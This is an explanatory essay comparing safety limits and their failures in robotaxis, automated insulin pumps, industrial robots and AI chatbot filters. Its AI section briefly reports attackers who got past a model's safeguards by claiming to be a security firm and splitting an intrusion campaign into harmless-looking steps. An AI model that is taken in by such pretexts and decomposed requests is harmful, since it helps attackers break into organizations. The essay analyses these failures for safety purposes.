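In a July filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the May events to its program giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both.

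The cars in Phoenix did not recognize the closure signs, so their world models wrongly represented closed lanes as open. A car can make this error even if its sensors work perfectly and its planner chooses a path that would be safe if the lane were open.

If a car detects that a lane is closed and enters it anyway, its specification is faulty. Its program weighs the closed lane against other dangers, as an exchange-rate design does, and gives the closure too little weight. Waymo changed the priorities rather than banning closed lanes absolutely. An absolute ban would prevent these entries, but it could also make a car hit a skidding lorry when the only way to avoid it was to drive between two cones into the closed lane.

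Waymo has not published a detailed cause for the autumn events, so it is unclear which assumption failed the second time, though it was certainly wrong to assume that the June update had solved the problem. Waymo may have made the same mistake with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it recalled its cars in December 2025 because some that had stopped for a bus set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. The school district in Austin recorded 19 cars passing stopped buses, five of them after Waymo had written to say that updates were in place (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes its letter). In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after the fix.

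The collision at the junction involved missing information. An officer's signal to stop still applies when a passing van hides the officer. A program that uses only its current view would lose the signal, so it needs to store the last signal and wait for a new one.

Taking the cars off freeways is a crude remedy but probably a reliable one, because a car can identify freeways from its map, even though it has repeatedly failed to recognize closed lanes. Trips would be slower, and some passengers may be injured if they travel instead in other cars that crash more often.

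California's regulator acted before anyone was hurt. A rule based only on recorded injuries would have let the cars continue until one hit a construction worker.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked SUV, that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that the child's injuries were minor. The car might be blameless under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), but investigators can also ask whether it should have been driving at 17 miles an hour past a school at that time of day.

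### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin programs use two layers of limits. Control-IQ, made by the pump company Tandem, predicts the wearer's glucose half an hour ahead. It reduces background insulin if the predicted level is getting low and stops it if the level is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. If the predicted level is above 180, the program can add an extra dose of 60% of the calculated correction, up to 6 units and at most once an hour. For a person whose glucose falls by 50 per unit of insulin, the full correction from a predicted 210 to the target of 110 is 2 units, so the program gives 1.2.

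Brown and colleagues (2019) tested the system on 168 people aged 14 or over in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Two-thirds used the system, and the rest used a glucose sensor with their usual insulin treatment. The system's users had glucose levels between 70 and 180 mg/dL for about 2.6 hours a day more than the other group (11 percentage points), and below 70 for about 13 minutes a day less (0.88 percentage points).

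The program did not keep anyone's blood sugar above 70 all the time. Users spent an average of about 1.6% of the trial below that level, or 23 minutes a day. The floor of 70 determines when the program stops giving insulin, but insulin already under the skin keeps working.

Nobody in either group had a severe low, one requiring another person's help. But the users had only about 56 person-years of treatment, so by the rule of three, the trial rules out only rates above about 5 severe lows per 100 person-years. One user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tube that delivers the insulin failed.

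In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), Russell and colleagues tested a program that needs only the user's weight to start and then adjusts its own insulin doses. Average glucose improved, but severe lows occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with standard care. Because the trial lasted only 13 weeks, those rates represent about ten events with the device and three with standard care, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore cannot show whether the device prevents severe lows or causes them.

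The open-source design described earlier has also been tested in a randomized trial. Burnside and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, gave a version of it to about half of 97 children and adults for 24 weeks. Its users' blood sugar was in the target range for 14 percentage points more of the time than the others', and no one in either group had severe low blood sugar.

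Recalls reveal faults that trials of a few hundred people are too small to find. Several recalls involved parts of the system outside the dosing calculation.

- **The user's input.** In 2023 Insulet warned that its Omnipod 5 phone app could ignore a decimal point if the user typed it first, turning ".5" units into 5. A cap of five units per dose would have let this mistake through.
- **The pump's mechanism.** Medtronic recalled more than 300,000 pumps from 2019 because a broken ring could leave the insulin cartridge loose, so that the pump delivered too much or too little. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 2,175 injuries and one death among the reports.
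- **The power supply.** In 2024 a version of Tandem's phone app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down. The FDA listed 224 injuries. Stopping insulin protects against a low, but it is not safe for long.
- **The sensor.** In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave readings that were too low. It had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected. Many of the people affected were dosing themselves, but an automated pump with such a sensor would obey its limits perfectly and withhold insulin that the person needed.

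Reports to a regulator do not establish that the reported fault caused the injury, and people with diabetes also have low blood sugar and ketoacidosis without a pump. On the trial evidence, automated insulin delivery is better than the usual treatment for most users. The recalls show that some of the remaining harm comes from hardware and software that a proof about the dosing formula would not cover.

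### Robots in factories and warehouses

The traditional limit on an industrial robot is a fence. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths involving robots in the national register of deaths at work. About 5,000 people die at work in the country each year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the robot-related deaths. In most cases the robot was moving under its own power, and many of the victims were struck during maintenance.

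A fence doesn't protect workers who have to go inside it when a robot breaks down. They rely on lockout, which means cutting the power and locking the switch off so that nobody can turn it back on. In 2016 a worker at a car-parts factory in Alabama and three colleagues entered a robot's enclosure to deal with a sensor fault without locking out the machinery. An arm started up and crushed her. The company, Ajin USA, later pleaded guilty to a criminal breach of the safety rules.

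Better software might not have prevented that death, because an arm that restarts when a fault clears may be working as designed. The failed assumption was that nobody would be within reach while the power was on. In 2023, a man in South Korea also died during work on a sensor. A robot that moved boxes of peppers seized him while he was inspecting it and pushed him against a conveyor belt, apparently because it could not tell him from a box.

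Less serious injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined the severe injuries that American employers reported to the federal safety agency from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27, mainly broken legs and feet. Mobile robots often share the floor with workers, so a fence cannot protect those workers.

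These counts do not give a rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots. They are also a poor measure of how often collaborative arms that obey the contact limits in the ISO standard hurt people. Employers have to report only injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. An arm that stays within the limits should cause nothing worse than pain or a bruise, which would not appear in the reports however often it happened.

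Robots can also injure people without touching them. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. A likely reason is that robots bring the shelves to the workers, who walk less but repeat the same movements faster. Limiting a robot's force or speed of impact does not prevent injuries caused by the pace of work that robots make possible.

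### Filters on general-purpose AI models

For chatbots, the usual runtime filter is a second program that checks for dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Fable 5 launched in June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This is gentler than refusing, because a biology student whose question triggers the filter by mistake still gets an answer. An attacker gets only what the weaker model can provide. This approach depends on the filter detecting dangerous requests and on the weaker model being unable to do serious damage.

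In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters improved. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, the pause restricts where a system operates because the more precise limits on what it does are not good enough.

People have already got past such safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The attackers claimed to work for a security company and split the job into steps that looked harmless on their own.

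Nobody can give a harm rate for chatbots that is comparable to Waymo's crash rate. A crash leaves a damaged car at a known place, but a chatbot company may never learn whether someone followed bad advice, or whether they would have found the same advice elsewhere.

### The sectors compared

The harm figures below count different things over different periods, so they do not rank the sectors by danger.

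| Sector | Kind of limit | Main assumption | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis on city streets | Collision avoidance within an approved area | The car recognizes what is around it | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers |
| Robotaxis on freeways | Staying out of closed lanes; since November 2026, no freeways | The car recognizes a closed lane; now, only that it recognizes a freeway | At least 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones in 2026, with no injuries reported in the autumn cases |
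| Insulin delivery | Suspension at a predicted low, plus caps on doses | The sensor, the settings and the pump are right | About 23 minutes a day below 70 in one trial; some severe lows; injuries linked to faulty equipment |
| Fenced robots | Separation and lockout | Nobody is within reach while the power is on | Most of 41 robot-related deaths in the US in 26 years |
| Robots that share space with workers | Limits on speed and force, or keeping a distance | The robot detects people, or any contact is mild | Broken legs and feet from mobile robots; no known rate for collaborative arms |
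| General-purpose AI models | Filters, weaker fallback models and restricted release | The filter recognizes dangerous requests | Some known misuse, including break-ins; total unknown |
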